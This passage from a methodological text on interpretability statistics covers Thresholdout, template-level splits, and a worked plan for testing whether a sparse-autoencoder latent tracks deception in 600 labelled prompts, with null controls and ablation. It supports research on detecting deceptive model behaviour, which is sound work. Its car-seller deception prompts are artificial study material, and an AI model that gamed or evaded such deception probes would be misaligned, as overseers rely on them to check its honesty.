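Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts software between the analyst and the test set. If a model's training and test accuracy agree within a tolerance, the software returns only the training accuracy. If they differ by more, it returns the test accuracy with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the analyst has used up the budget, the software stops returning results. This prevented the overfitting in the simulation. In a second version with 20 weakly informative predictors, the analyst still found a good classifier. But the tolerance was 0.04, so the reported accuracy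 could be wrong by that much. Dwork and colleagues also used settings less strict than their proof requires.

Thresholdout is therefore of little use with a few hundred prompts. With 200, the standard error alone is about 0.035. Another result from the same paper is easier to apply. If each check of the test data returns only "pass" or "fail", ten checks can produce at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences of answers, and the researcher can correct for all of them. By a standard bound, a 95% interval for accuracy on 200 prompts is ±0.10 for a single planned test and ±0.16 after ten pass-or-fail answers.

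### A worked study with 600 prompts

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that one latent stands for deception. The researcher has 600 labelled prompts, built from 60 templates that each have five deceptive and five honest versions. In one template, a seller describes a used car, hiding a fault in the deceptive versions and admitting it in the honest ones. The researcher will search three layers, each with an SAE of 16,384 latents, for a total of 49,152.

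The researcher splits the data by template. A latent that responds to the phrase "runs perfectly" might separate all ten car prompts even if it has nothing to do with deception. If the researcher split the prompts at random, using half for selection, only about one test prompt in 500 would have no other prompt from its template in the selection set.

| Stage | Templates | Prompts | What the researcher does | What is frozen afterwards |
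|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | – | – | Checks labels, removes duplicates, assigns templates at random | SAEs, layers, split, ranking rule, pass mark |
| Selection | 30 | 300 | Ranks 49,152 latents by AUC | A shortlist of five latents |
| Tuning | 10 | 100 | Compares the five, using either the last token or the highest activation over all tokens | One latent, one way of reading it, a firing threshold and a written description |
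| Test | 20 | 200 | Runs the planned test once | The result |

In the preparation stage, the researcher should choose the SAEs without using the deception labels. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues took a similar approach in their neutrino study. They compared SAEs only on measures such as how well they rebuilt the activations and how many latents never fired, and they fixed every threshold before the evaluation.

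With 150 prompts per class in the selection set, the best of 49,152 independent null latents would reach an AUC of about 0.64, so a shortlisted latent should score well above that. If the shortlist looks absurd, the researcher may need to change the ranking rule, and can still do so at this stage using only the selection prompts. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, for example, ranking latents by how often they fired returned only latents that were always on, all with "the" as their top token.

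The tuning stage compares ten options: five latents, each read in two ways. If all ten had a true AUC of 0.85 and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the winner's score on 100 prompts would be about 0.03 too high, so the researcher does not present that score as the result. At this stage the researcher also reads the texts on which the latent fires, looks for confounders such as length, and writes down exactly what the test will measure.

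Before opening the test set, the researcher can check the code by shuffling labels within each template and running all the stages 200 times. The test AUCs should average 0.50. With 100 shuffled prompts per class, the standard error of that average is about 0.003, so an average of 0.52 would clearly indicate a leak.

Suppose the latent scores 0.90 on the selection set, 0.88 on the tuning set and 0.84 on the test set. If the 200 test prompts were independent, the 95% interval would be about ±0.06. But prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, and a correlation of 0.1 between them would widen the interval to roughly ±0.08. The researcher can estimate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole templates. The paper should report 0.84 with an interval of about 0.76 to 0.92, the 49,152 latents searched, the size of each set, and any other test run on the 200 prompts. It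 can include 0.90 and 0.88 if it labels them as selection and tuning scores.

If the latent scores 0.58 instead, the researcher reports that score. Trying the next latent on the shortlist requires new templates, because reusing the test set would make it a second tuning set. Alternatively, the researcher could plan from the start to test all five latents and use a 99% interval for each, which is about 30% wider than a 95% interval.

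A high test AUC supports the claim that the latent tracks deception in prompts like these, but not that the model uses the latent. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues' latent for bright, clean events had passed every check, but ablating it changed the error in the predicted direction by only 0.034 degrees. Ablating unrelated latents that fired about as often changed it by 0.024 degrees. To make a causal claim as well, the researcher needs to set a separate plan and pass mark for the ablation before opening the test set.

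### Does splitting waste scarce examples?

In this design, the search uses only half of the prompts, and the final estimate only a third. Hawkins and colleagues objected to the same kind of waste in chemistry. The smaller search matters little for a strong latent. The best null latent reaches an AUC of about 0.64 by chance with 300 prompts and about 0.60 with all 600, so a latent with a true AUC of 0.85 will easily beat it either way. But a latent with a true AUC of 0.65 would nearly always win with 600 prompts and only slightly more often than not with 300. The objection therefore holds for weak effects, where splitting can lose a real discovery.

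However, searching all 600 prompts would leave the researcher without a fair score. Shuffling the labels could show that the winner was probably not luck, but not whether its AUC was nearer 0.60 or 0.70. Researchers who only want predictions can avoid most of the waste with nested cross-validation, which uses every case for both training and testing, as in the study of 100 requests described earlier. Those who want to name a latent can often write more prompts, which costs far less than synthesising compounds or recruiting patients. The new prompts need new templates, because another 50 prompts about used-car sellers would add little information.

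If the researcher cannot find more templates, they can split the existing ones into two halves, choose a latent on each half and test it on the other. If the two choices differ, the data do not support naming either latent. If they match, the average of the latent's two test scores uses all 600 prompts. That average is slightly too high, because the latent had to rank first on both halves, but the excess is negligible for a latent that scores far above the others.
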